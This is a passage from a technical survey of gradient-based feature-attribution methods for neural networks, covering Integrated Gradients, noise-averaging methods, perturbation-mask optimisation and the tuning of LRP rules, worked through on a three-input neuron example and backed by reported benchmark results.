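The exact scores sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. Users can therefore check whether $m$ is large enough by seeing how close the sum of the approximate scores comes to this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

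For the three-input neuron with a zero baseline, the points on the line are $(2t, t, 2t)$ and their weighted sum is $t$. The neuron is therefore active everywhere past the baseline, so the average gradient is (1, 1, −1) and the Integrated Gradients scores are (2, 1, −2), the same as LRP-0's. These scores do not reflect that the neuron switches off halfway through the removal of $x_1$, because the line lowers all three inputs in proportion, never $x_1$ alone.

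Why average gradients and not LRP scores? Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Take these two formulas:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) .$$

The two networks always produce the same output. For the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other. DeepLIFT and LRP therefore violate the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same scores. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A user who wants to know how a particular network computes its output may want the scores to reflect its internal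 structure.

### Expected gradients

Integrated Gradients still depends on its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image. With a black baseline, black pixels get no score, as with occlusion, even if they are the evidence. The three-input neuron's scores also depend on the baseline. From (0, 0, 2), the neuron becomes active only two thirds of the way along the line, and the scores are (0.67, 0.33, 0).

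Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average over baselines drawn from the training data $D$:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D,\; t \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - b_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i} \right] .$$

Computing a full integral for every baseline would take a lot of compute. Expected gradients instead draws a random training example and a random point on the line from that example to the input, then runs one backward pass there. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the example, and averages these products over many draws. The exact scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. If the neuron's baselines are (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2) with equal probability, the exact scores are (1.33, 0.67, −1), halfway between the two sets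 of Integrated Gradients scores.

Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures that keep or remove features according to their scores. Expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of them. Most of the margins were small. On one measure, for example, expected gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10. The reported p-value of 0.000072 comes from a test that treats the 18 measures as independent, even though they all evaluate the same attributions on related tasks.

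Random sampling has a clearer advantage during training. Erion and colleagues penalise a model for undesirable attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels, which requires computing new attributions at every training step. One sample per step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. Integrated Gradients would need dozens or hundreds of passes at each step.

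*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines only from the line between the original baseline and the input. Averaging over them is equivalent to a single integral along that line, with more weight on gradients near the input. Uniform sampling gives the neuron scores of (1, 0.5, −1), which sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

### How the altered inputs decide the scores

The neuron's gradient is (1, 1, −1) when the neuron is active and zero otherwise. Any average of the gradient over altered inputs is therefore (1, 1, −1) times the share of those inputs on which the neuron is active.

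Suppose each feature is either on, with its actual value, or off, with the value zero. This gives eight patterns. The neuron is active when only $x_1$, only $x_2$, only those two, or all three features are on. In the other four patterns the sum is zero or negative, and the gradient counts as zero. The average gradient over the eight patterns is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and multiplying it by the input gives (1, 0.5, −1), half the scores of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

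| Altered inputs | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line from (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Line from (0, 0, 2) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Lines from both baselines | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 |
| Eight on/off patterns | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 1$, times input | 1.44 | 0.72 | −1.44 | 0.72 |

Every row uses the same model, input and backward pass. Only the perturbations differ, and changing them moves the score of $x_1$ from 0.67 to 2. Completeness is not enough to decide which perturbations to use, since the first three rows all satisfy it.

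The scores also depend on how a method weights the gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes path methods as ways of dividing each small change in output among the features. Integrated Gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the derivatives, while a variant called Important Direction Gradient Integration uses their squares. Squaring discards the sign, so the variant would give each of the neuron's inputs a score of 0.33, even though $x_3$ lowers the neuron's output.

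### Altering the weights

A method can also alter the network instead of the input. Changing the weights changes the activations, so methods that run backward passes on altered networks are hybrids too. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups them with SmoothGrad as methods that add noise to reduce noise.

**NoiseGrad** multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, computes an attribution on the altered network and averages over several such networks:

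$$R(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} R\big(x;\, W \cdot \eta^{(k)}\big) , \qquad \eta^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I) .$$

NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights and aims to move the decision boundary towards the input, whereas SmoothGrad moves the input towards the boundary. Bykov and colleagues set the noise so that the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance, and found that ten samples were enough. They also propose FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the weights and the input, with half the usual amount on each.

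They tested the methods on handwritten digits placed on photographic backgrounds, with the gradient's absolute size as the basic attribution and 256 test images.

| Method | Share of top pixels on the digit | Faithfulness correlation | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
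| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

FusionGrad's averaging made the maps much more stable, cutting max-sensitivity to a fifth of the plain gradient's. It made them only slightly better at predicting perturbation effects, raising faithfulness correlation by 0.03, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.15 between images.

**Bayesian LRP** measures the spread of the relevance scores as well as their centre. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of one fixed value, so each input has a distribution of explanations. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, approximate this distribution with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They leave dropout on after training, run LRP on each thinned network and report percentiles of every pixel's relevance. If a pixel's relevance is positive at the 5th percentile,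 it is positive in 95% of the sampled explanations. Low percentiles therefore give cautious maps, while high percentiles also include pixels that matter in only some of the sampled networks.

Applying dropout to the neuron's own inputs, with probability one half and no rescaling, again produces the eight on/off patterns. LRP-0 gives $x_1$ a relevance of 2 in three patterns and 0 in the other five, so its 5th percentile is 0 and its 95th is 2. The relevance of $x_3$ is −2 when all inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so its percentiles are −2 and 0. The cautious 5th-percentile map is (0, 0, −2), which contains no positive evidence, and the 95th-percentile map is (2, 1, 0).

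Bykov and colleagues compared these percentile maps with ordinary LRP-ε by pixel flipping, replacing the removed pixels with random values. They used 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 ImageNet photographs from ten random classes. For the photographs, they used VGG-16 and took 100 dropout samples per image. On both collections, removing pixels in the order given by the 5th-percentile map initially lowered the score faster than using ordinary LRP's order, especially over the first 12% of pixels. The median map gave results much like those of ordinary LRP.

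The cautious map is thus better at finding the few most important pixels, but Bykov and colleagues note that it is less sensitive to moderately relevant ones. The improvement doesn't show that the percentiles are calibrated measures of certainty, because pixel flipping tests only the ranking of pixels. In one photograph of a castle, ordinary LRP gave a lamppost positive relevance, but its relevance was negative at the 5th percentile. The relevance of a watermark on a photograph of a horse stayed positive at that percentile, which is stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the watermark than a single LRP map would be.

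*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) calls the 5th-percentile map an intersection of explanations and the 95th-percentile map a union. It also applies these percentiles to Integrated Gradients.

### Choosing the path

The straight line is only one route from the baseline to the input. The neuron's inputs can also change from zero to their actual values one at a time. In the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the output goes from 0 to 2, then to 3, then to 1, and the scores are (2, 1, −2). In the order $x_3, x_1, x_2$, the output stays at 0 until the last step, and the scores are (0, 1, 0). Both sets sum to 1. The average over all six orders is the Shapley value, (1.33, 0.83, −1.17), and Sarpong and Commey call path methods its continuous analogue.

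Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path by proving that it is the only one that, for every function, gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Kapishnikov and colleagues reply that an attribution always concerns one given network, and that for this network other paths may also give such features equal scores.

They leave the straight line to reduce noise. In their measurements, the gradient was about ten times as large as its component along the path, so most of it had little to do with the change in output. For one image, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the line, but the gradients stayed large. These irrelevant gradients tend to point in similar directions, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

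Guided Integrated Gradients avoids them by first moving the pixels with the smallest derivatives. This makes no difference on the neuron, because the three derivatives always have the same size. On ImageNet with the Inception classifier, it improved the agreement between attribution maps and human annotations of the object from 0.655 to 0.712, where 1 is perfect. On retina scans the agreement fell from 0.833 to 0.619, but forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863. Adding SmoothGrad to ordinary Integrated Gradients gave a higher score on ImageNet, 0.773, but reduced the retina result to 0.637. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that retina scans need sparser maps than smoothing produces.

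*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* chooses the path from the image alone. For each colour channel, it treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns $u_i v_i^{\top}$ with strengths $d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots$. In photographs the strong patterns usually carry the broad shapes and the weak ones carry texture and noise. The path adds the strong patterns first:

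$$\gamma(t) = b + \sum_i c_i(t)\, d_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} , \qquad c_i(t) = \min\!\left( \max\!\left( \frac{t - \tau_i}{\omega},\, 0 \right),\, 1 \right) .$$

Pattern $i$ starts to appear at $\tau_i = (1 - \omega)(1 - d_i/d_1)$ and is complete at $\tau_i + \omega$. The overlap $\omega$ is 0.4 by default, and $\omega = 1$ gives a straight-line path. The method multiplies the gradient at each point on the path by the next small change in the image, then adds up the products.

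The experiments cover ten methods, three image collections and three classifiers. The main measure, DiffID, is the model's confidence as pixels are added in order of their scores, minus its confidence as pixels are removed in the same order. Spectral Integrated Gradients had the highest DiffID in seven of the nine settings. On ImageNet with ResNet-18 it reached 0.342, compared with 0.251 for the guided version and 0.159 for the straight-line path. Two methods that use a generative model to keep the path close to realistic images scored 0.150 and 0.160, about the same as the straight-line path, so realism alone did not improve the score.

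Much of the spectral path's advantage depends on the black baseline. In a separate test on 500 ImageNet images, the spectral path scored 0.345 and the straight line 0.156 with a black baseline. With a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, the scores were 0.314 and 0.304. Changing the baseline therefore raised the straight line's score almost as much as switching to the spectral path did. The spectral path's score varied less across baselines, which helps when no baseline is clearly right.

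Coarse-to-fine order does not explain the whole gain either. A path built from fixed cosine waves also goes from coarse to fine, but its DiffID averaged 0.27 over the nine settings, compared with 0.40 for the spectral path and about 0.29 for the straight line. On text, where strong patterns do not necessarily convey the main meaning, the default spectral path did worse than the straight line on three of four models.

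### Counting backward passes

The cost of all these methods grows with the number of altered copies, not with the number of features. These are recommended or typical settings:

| Method | Backward passes per explanation |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP | 1 |
| NoiseGrad | 10 |
| SmoothGrad | 50 |
| Expected gradients | 100 |
| Bayesian LRP | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 200 |
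| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 200 |

Even 300 passes are few compared with removing every pixel of an image separately, but averaging them is much slower than running a single backward pass. At the speed Samek and colleagues measured for LRP on VGG-16, averaging 100 passes would produce about two explanations per second, roughly the speed of patch-wise occlusion.

The methods also differ in how well their passes run in parallel. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients can generate all their altered inputs in advance, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. Guided Integrated Gradients uses each gradient to find the next point, so it must run its 200 passes for an image one after another. The spectral path chooses its points without gradients and took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for the straight line. SAMP, which searches for its path by trial, averaged 2,040 steps and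 took about 12 seconds.

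## Finding perturbation masks by gradient descent

Mask methods use gradients only to search for an informative perturbation, which then serves as the explanation. For a photograph of a truck, it might be the smallest area that, when blurred, stops the classifier from recognising the truck. Averaging methods instead compute scores from the gradients at altered inputs.

A mask $m$ assigns each feature a number between 0 and 1. A feature keeps its value at 1, takes its baseline value at 0, and becomes a mixture of the two in between:

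$$x_m = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot b ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. An image has too many on/off masks to try them all. With fractions, gradient descent can adjust the whole mask a little at a time. Each step takes a forward pass on the masked input and a backward pass that gives the output's response to a change in every mask value.

### Deletion and preservation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up two objectives. The deletion objective lowers the output while removing little:

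$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f(x_m) .$$

The preservation objective keeps the output high while retaining little:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_i m_i - f(x_m) .$$

The weight λ is the price of removing or retaining one more feature.

If the search for a deletion mask starts from the unmasked input and uses a zero baseline, the initial derivative of the output with respect to $m_i$ is $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which is gradient × input. Later steps recompute the derivatives on partly masked inputs, so the search can account for changes in slope that a single backward pass misses.

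For the three-input neuron, the masked output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2m_1 + m_2 - 2m_3)$. Deleting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone brings it to 0 with the same penalty, so the deletion objective ranks them equally under on/off masks, although gradient × input gives $x_1$ twice the score of $x_2$. Fractional masks break the tie, because removing half of $x_1$ is enough to bring the output to 0, whereas $x_2$ has to be removed completely. Gradient descent with small steps therefore settles on the mask (0.5, 1, 1), which does not show that deleting $x_2$ would also have worked.

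The preservation objective has a different weakness. Keeping only $x_1$ and $x_2$ raises the output from 1 to 3, because the mask removes the input that lowered it. A preservation mask can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it was in the full input. The best mask also depends on the penalty λ. It keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ when λ is below 1, only $x_1$ when λ is between 1 and 2, and nothing when λ is above 2.

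### Artificial masks

A more serious objection is that, in deep networks, gradient descent settles on any mask that easily lowers the output, including one that removes no evidence but adds a pattern that disrupts the network. Fong and Vedaldi found such artificial masks when they left the search unconstrained. Their mask for a photograph of a cup had structured swirls along the rim, and their mask for a pole against the sky had sharp artefacts in the sky but left the pole unchanged.

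*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from Oregon State University, compares these masks to adversarial examples, which are tiny optimised changes to an image that flip its predicted class. Both are found by nearly the same optimisation, and a finer mask has more freedom to produce adversarial changes. A mask that does so lowers the network's output but explains little about how the network classified the original photograph.

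Fong and Vedaldi respond by restricting the masks:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert^{\beta} + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[ f\big((x^{\tau})_m\big) \big] .$$

The second term, the total variation, discourages ragged masks by penalising differences between neighbouring mask values. The third averages the output over copies $x^{\tau}$ of the image shifted by a few pixels, so a pattern that works in only one exact position loses its effect. The mask has only 28 × 28 values, which the method enlarges and blurs before use. The baseline is a blurred copy of the image, because flat colours and noise create sharp contrasts more easily than blurring does.

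Gradient descent ran for 300 steps per image on the classifier GoogLeNet. The main test blurred the tightest box around the strongest part of each attribution map and recorded the class probability. The learned masks needed the smallest boxes, on average, to suppress the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. In one photograph of a truck, blurring the bumper highlighted by a backward method raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the mask sharply lowered it.

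They also tested whether the masks were artificial by simplifying those of 5,000 images to smooth on/off shapes. The scores still fell quickly, whether the masked regions were replaced with blur, noise or a constant colour. The masks' effect therefore did not depend only on fine patterns or on one baseline.

Results were weaker in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the named object. The masks succeeded in 37.5% of cases on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, compared with 36.4% for the plain gradient and 44.5% for occlusion. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the masks failed on very small objects and attributed this to the penalties on mask size and roughness.

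### A fixed area instead of penalty weights

Output, size and roughness have no common unit, so it is hard to say what a given pair of penalty weights means. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the retained share of the image, $a$, and optimise only the output:

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \mathrm{area}(m) = a}{\arg\max} \; f(x_m) ,$$

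where $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of smooth masks. They repeat the search for several areas and take the smallest one that brings the output back to its original level:

$$a^{*} = \min \{ a : f(x_{m_a}) \ge f(x) \} .$$

The mask at $a^{*}$ is the extremal perturbation.

To fix the mask's area at $a$, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with a list in which a share $1 - a$ of the entries are zeros and the rest are ones. It penalises the squared difference, which also pushes the values towards 0 or 1. This penalty still has a weight, but the weight is so large that the area is effectively fixed.

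For smoothness, the method builds the mask $m$ from a coarser mask $\bar m$:

$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u - v)\, \bar{m}(v) .$$

The kernel $k$ is a soft-edged disc. Taking the maximum keeps the mask's peaks at 1, whereas ordinary blurring would lower them, and still prevents edges sharper than the disc's. In practice, a softened maximum replaces the exact one so that more mask values receive a gradient.

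For the neuron, the best one-feature mask keeps $x_1$ and gives an output of 2. This already exceeds 1, so $x_1$ alone is the extremal perturbation. Fixing the area separates $x_1$ from $x_2$, but the output still overshoots. Overshooting also occurred in VGG-16, where the best 15% of one image scored higher than the whole image. Fong and colleagues found that larger masks consistently gave higher outputs for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. But they tested only areas below $a^{*}$, so the figure does not measure how common overshooting is.

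Their main comparison was again the pointing game. With VGG-16 on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC, extremal perturbations scored 88.0%, RISE 86.9%, Grad-CAM 86.6% and the gradient 76.3%. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the classifier's output for the masked image. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.6%. On COCO, Grad-CAM scored higher than extremal perturbations, with 54.2% against 51.5%. The pointing game is an indirect test of an explanation, since a classifier may rely on the background.

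The same search also works on channels inside a network. For one image, keeping 25 of the 528 channels in a GoogLeNet layer was enough to restore the class score.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, avoid rewarding an overshoot by matching the original output instead of maximising it. Their method, SEAMS, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ \lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \rVert^2 \big] + \lambda \alpha ,$$

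where $g$ is the output to preserve, $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly altered copy of the masked image, and $\alpha$ is a learned budget for the size of the mask. An output above the original now counts as an error, just like one below it. SEAMS fills the removed regions with a mixture of blurred and heavily distorted copies of the same image, so that leftover colours and textures are less likely to sustain the output.

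With λ below 1 wherever there is a price per feature, four objectives select four different results for the neuron:

| Objective | Best on/off mask | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove $x_1$ or remove $x_2$ | 0 |
| Preservation | Keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 3 |
| Extremal perturbation | Keep $x_1$ | 2 |
| Matching the original output | Keep $x_2$ | 1 |

Each mask is correct for its own objective, so a user has to know the objective to read the mask.

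### Integrated gradients as the descent direction

Gradient descent can also stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, point out that a deletion search has a useful clue. The fully masked image already has a very low output, and only the penalties stop the search from choosing it. Their method, I-GOS, uses that image to set the direction, by averaging gradients along the line from the current mask to the all-zero mask:

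$$\bar{\nabla} f(m) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f\big(x_{(s/S)\,m}\big)}{\partial m} , \qquad S = 20 .$$

I-GOS starts from the unmasked image and adds fresh noise to it at each of the 20 points. It combines the averaged gradient with the ordinary gradients of the size and total-variation penalties. It then tries a large step against this direction and shortens the step until the objective falls far enough. Finally, it clips the mask values to between 0 and 1 and repeats the process. The procedure has no convergence proof, but Qi and colleagues never saw it diverge.

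Without noise, the neuron's averaged gradient at the full mask is 0.525 × (2, 1, −2), which points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient. I-GOS has no advantage here because the neuron's deletion objective has no poor local optimum to avoid.

They tested I-GOS on 5,000 ImageNet images. The deletion score is the area under the pixel-flipping curve, so lower is better. The insertion score is the corresponding area when pixels return to a blurred image, highest-scored first, and higher is better. These are the results for VGG-19 with masks at full resolution:

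| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| Meaningful perturbations | 0.048 | 0.416 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.514 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.066 | 0.255 |

Both mask methods optimise something close to the deletion score, so insertion is the fairer comparison, and I-GOS is only slightly ahead of RISE on insertion. The evidence for the new descent direction itself is stronger. With 28 × 28 masks and the penalty weights that best suited the older method, I-GOS reduced the total objective to 0.224, compared with 0.335 for the older method.

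### How far the constraints work

When Qi and colleagues removed the total-variation penalty from I-GOS, the deletion score improved from 0.034 to 0.031, but the insertion score fell from 0.525 to 0.371. A better deletion score can therefore indicate an artificial mask. Removing the noise made both scores worse. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the mask found without noise seemed only to break each leg, while the mask found with noise covered the legs completely.

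*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that, even with these constraints, I-GOS tends to find masks that break important features without covering them, especially at high resolution. Its successor, iGOS++, optimises deletion and preservation together, which raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at full resolution. On chest X-rays, iGOS++ masks sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner. A separate test confirmed that the network diagnosed COVID-19 in some patients from the character alone. Removing such characters from the data made classifiers generalise better.

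Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measured the artefacts directly. Their hallucination score is the number of edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original, divided by the number of edges in the original. On 500 ImageNet images, masks without smoothness constraints scored extremely high, and one of them formed the shape of a barn. Smooth masks limited to 20% of the image scored close to zero.

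A smooth mask therefore avoids creating new edges, though it might still distort the network's output in ways that counting edges would not detect. It also cannot separate a relevant detail from irrelevant details beside it. Kolek and colleagues proposed ShearletX, which masks an image's edges and textures instead of its pixels. They proved that this creates no new edges in an idealised continuous image, and in practice it created few. ShearletX takes five times as long to compute as a smooth mask.

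In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) restrict the shape further, to a single closed curve described by a few numbers. They compared it with smooth extremal masks on 100 ImageNet images. For a ResNet-50, the smooth masks had the higher faithfulness correlation (0.091 against 0.050). For DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, the contour had the higher correlation (0.045 against −0.052). All four values are close to zero, so neither shape predicted perturbation effects well. The contour also fits elongated objects poorly.

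Even when the search uses no gradients, the shape of the masks matters. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of settings for methods that sample their masks. How they divided the image into segments had a large effect on the results, while the formula that turned outputs into scores had little. The baseline also has to suit the model. According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), ResNets seem to treat plain colours as uninformative, but a vision transformer often treated them as evidence for particular classes.

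Several masks can be equally good, and no constraint on their shape solves this problem. The Oregon State group divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. They used beam search, which extends the most promising sets one patch at a time and needs no gradients. For about 80% of the images, 20% of the area was enough, and at this resolution beam search found smaller regions than I-GOS did. About 30% of the images had more than one sufficient region, even when the regions could share at most one patch. The neuron also has more than one sufficient set of inputs, since either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone keeps its output at 1 or higher.

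Showing only one region can mislead people. In a user study, participants predicted how a network would respond to partly covered images. Single heatmaps did not improve their predictions, but a diagram of several sufficient regions raised accuracy from 57% to 86%.

### Counterfactuals with feature scores

For tabular data such as loan applications, a perturbation can also show what would have to change for the decision to be different. An altered input that receives the desired class is a counterfactual. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) combines a gradient search for counterfactuals with feature attribution.

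GradCFA starts from several random inputs and optimises them together. Its loss rewards reaching the desired class, staying close to the original, changing few features, resembling real data and offering varied alternatives. Users can fix a feature or allow it to change in one direction only. If the loss remains too high, the method adds noise to the changed features and resumes the search. The attribution comes from gradients along the way:

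$$R_i = \left\lVert \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial f(x'_t)}{\partial x'_{t,i}} \right\rVert ,$$

where $x'_t$ is the candidate counterfactual at step $t$.

On the test portion of a dataset of 690 credit applications with 14 features, GradCFA averaged 0.81 over five quality measures. Three earlier counterfactual methods, DiCE, Wachter and CARE, averaged 0.71, 0.64 and 0.63. The comparison gives GradCFA an advantage, because its loss targets all five qualities and Sanderson and colleagues tuned its settings on the test data. Wachter's method still made the smallest changes. A counterfactual that resembles real data may still not give usable advice. In an example on obesity, all five counterfactuals made a 1.75-metre-tall person 3 to 10 centimetres shorter.

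One test of the feature scores was to hold a single feature fixed and run GradCFA's search again. With the top-ranked feature, prior default, held fixed, GradCFA found no valid counterfactual. With income fixed, the network's confidence in the desired class was 0.54. With debt, the lowest-ranked feature, fixed, it was 0.77, almost the same as the 0.78 reached when every feature could change. These results support the ranking, at least as a measure of how much each feature matters in reaching the other class. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, also gave the same top feature as GradCFA in each of the three datasets.

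However, the scores are average gradients at candidate inputs with the sign discarded, so they do not measure contributions to the original output. For the three-input neuron, all three features get the same score whatever path the search takes, because the neuron's gradient is always either (1, 1, −1) or zero.

### Passes per explanation

Each backward pass needs its own forward pass. I-GOS also needs extra forward passes to choose its step size.

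| Method | Steps | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbations | 300 | 300 |
| Extremal perturbations, one area | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Extremal perturbations, six areas | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| I-GOS | about 13 | about 260 |
| SEAMS | 2,000 | at least 2,000 |
| GradCFA | several thousand | two per step |

The steps have to run one after another, but I-GOS can compute the 20 gradients within each step in parallel. On one GPU, I-GOS took about 6 seconds per full-resolution ResNet-50 mask, compared with 17 seconds for meaningful perturbations with a limit of 500 steps and less than one second for Integrated Gradients. Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal avoid the search by training a second network that produces a mask in a single forward pass. Every classifier then needs its own mask network, which Qi and colleagues describe as difficult to train.

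## Choosing relevance propagation rules by perturbation tests

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass per explanation, but the user first has to choose a propagation rule for every layer and a parameter for most of the rules. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so choosing among LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ and LRP-αβ for each one gives $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible composites, not counting the choices of ε, γ and α.

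To choose a composite by perturbation tests, an engineer can explain some sample images with each candidate, remove pixels according to their relevance scores and measure how the model's output changes. The engineer then uses the composite with the best result for all later images.

### Composites chosen by eye

Early users of LRP applied the same rule to every layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the drawbacks with a photograph of a cat and a dog. LRP-0 gave a noisy map because it inherits the shattered gradient of a deep network. LRP-αβ gave clean maps, but it highlighted much the same areas for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog". The rule sends relevance to whatever activates the neurons strongly, and both animals do that whichever class the user asks about.

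Practitioners gradually settled on composites that use each rule in the layers where its weakness does the least harm. In the fully connected layers near the output, they use LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a very small ε, to keep the map specific to one class. In the convolutional layers, they use LRP-αβ with an α of 1 or 2, which avoids the shattering. At the input, they often use the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Extending the flat rule to more of the lower layers makes the map coarser.

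People adopted this recipe because the maps looked better. To test it with numbers, Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box that human annotators drew around the object:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}} .$$

The experiments used about 10,000 PASCAL VOC photographs with CaffeNet, a fairly shallow classifier, and 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. In this table, an object is small if its bounding box covers at most a quarter of the image.

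| Rules | VOC, all | VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at input | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat rule at input | 0.535 | 0.301 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, in every layer | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Equal relevance for every pixel | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

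The composites are clearly better on VOC, where many photographs contain objects of several classes and a map that highlights every object is penalized. This fault lowers scores less on ImageNet because its annotations cover one class per image. There, LRP-αβ in every layer even outperforms the α = 1 composite over all images.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning its parameters. The VOC results support this. For small objects, replacing the uniform α = 1 rule with the α = 1 composite raised the share from 0.163 to 0.301, while changing α to 2 added only 0.006. On ImageNet, though, the composite added 0.041 and changing α added 0.050, so the parameter mattered at least as much there.

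The measure gives a higher score when relevance falls on the object, which is right only if the network relies on the object. A perturbation test checked this for the two networks by covering either the object's box or everything outside it with the mean colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the rest of the image, especially for small objects. The ranking of the composites did not use this test, so the recommended composite is ordinary LRP rather than a hybrid.

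Later composites often replace LRP-αβ with LRP-γ. *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022) lists two such composites for VGG networks, counting activation and pooling steps as layers. The first uses LRP-γ with a γ of 0.25 up to layer 16, LRP-ε with an ε of 0.25 up to layer 30, and LRP-0 after that. The second lowers γ in steps, from 0.5 near the input through 0.25 and 0.1 to 0 near the output. Both use the box rule at the pixels, which accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Both aim to suppress negative contributions most strongly near the input, but this aim does not determine whether γ there should be 0.25 or 0.5.

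### The tuning problem

Let $\theta$ list the rule and parameter of every layer, and let $R_\theta(x)$ be the LRP attribution that results. Given sample inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$ and a perturbation score $Q$, such as the AOPC, tuning means finding

$$\theta^{*} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Q\big(R_\theta(x^{(n)}),\, f,\, x^{(n)}\big) .$$

All the perturbations take place during this search, and a new input $x$ simply receives the attribution $R_{\theta^{*}}(x)$.

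For the three-input neuron under LRP-γ, $\theta$ is a single number. The scores are

$$R = \frac{(2 + 2\gamma,\; 1 + \gamma,\; -2)}{1 + 3\gamma} .$$

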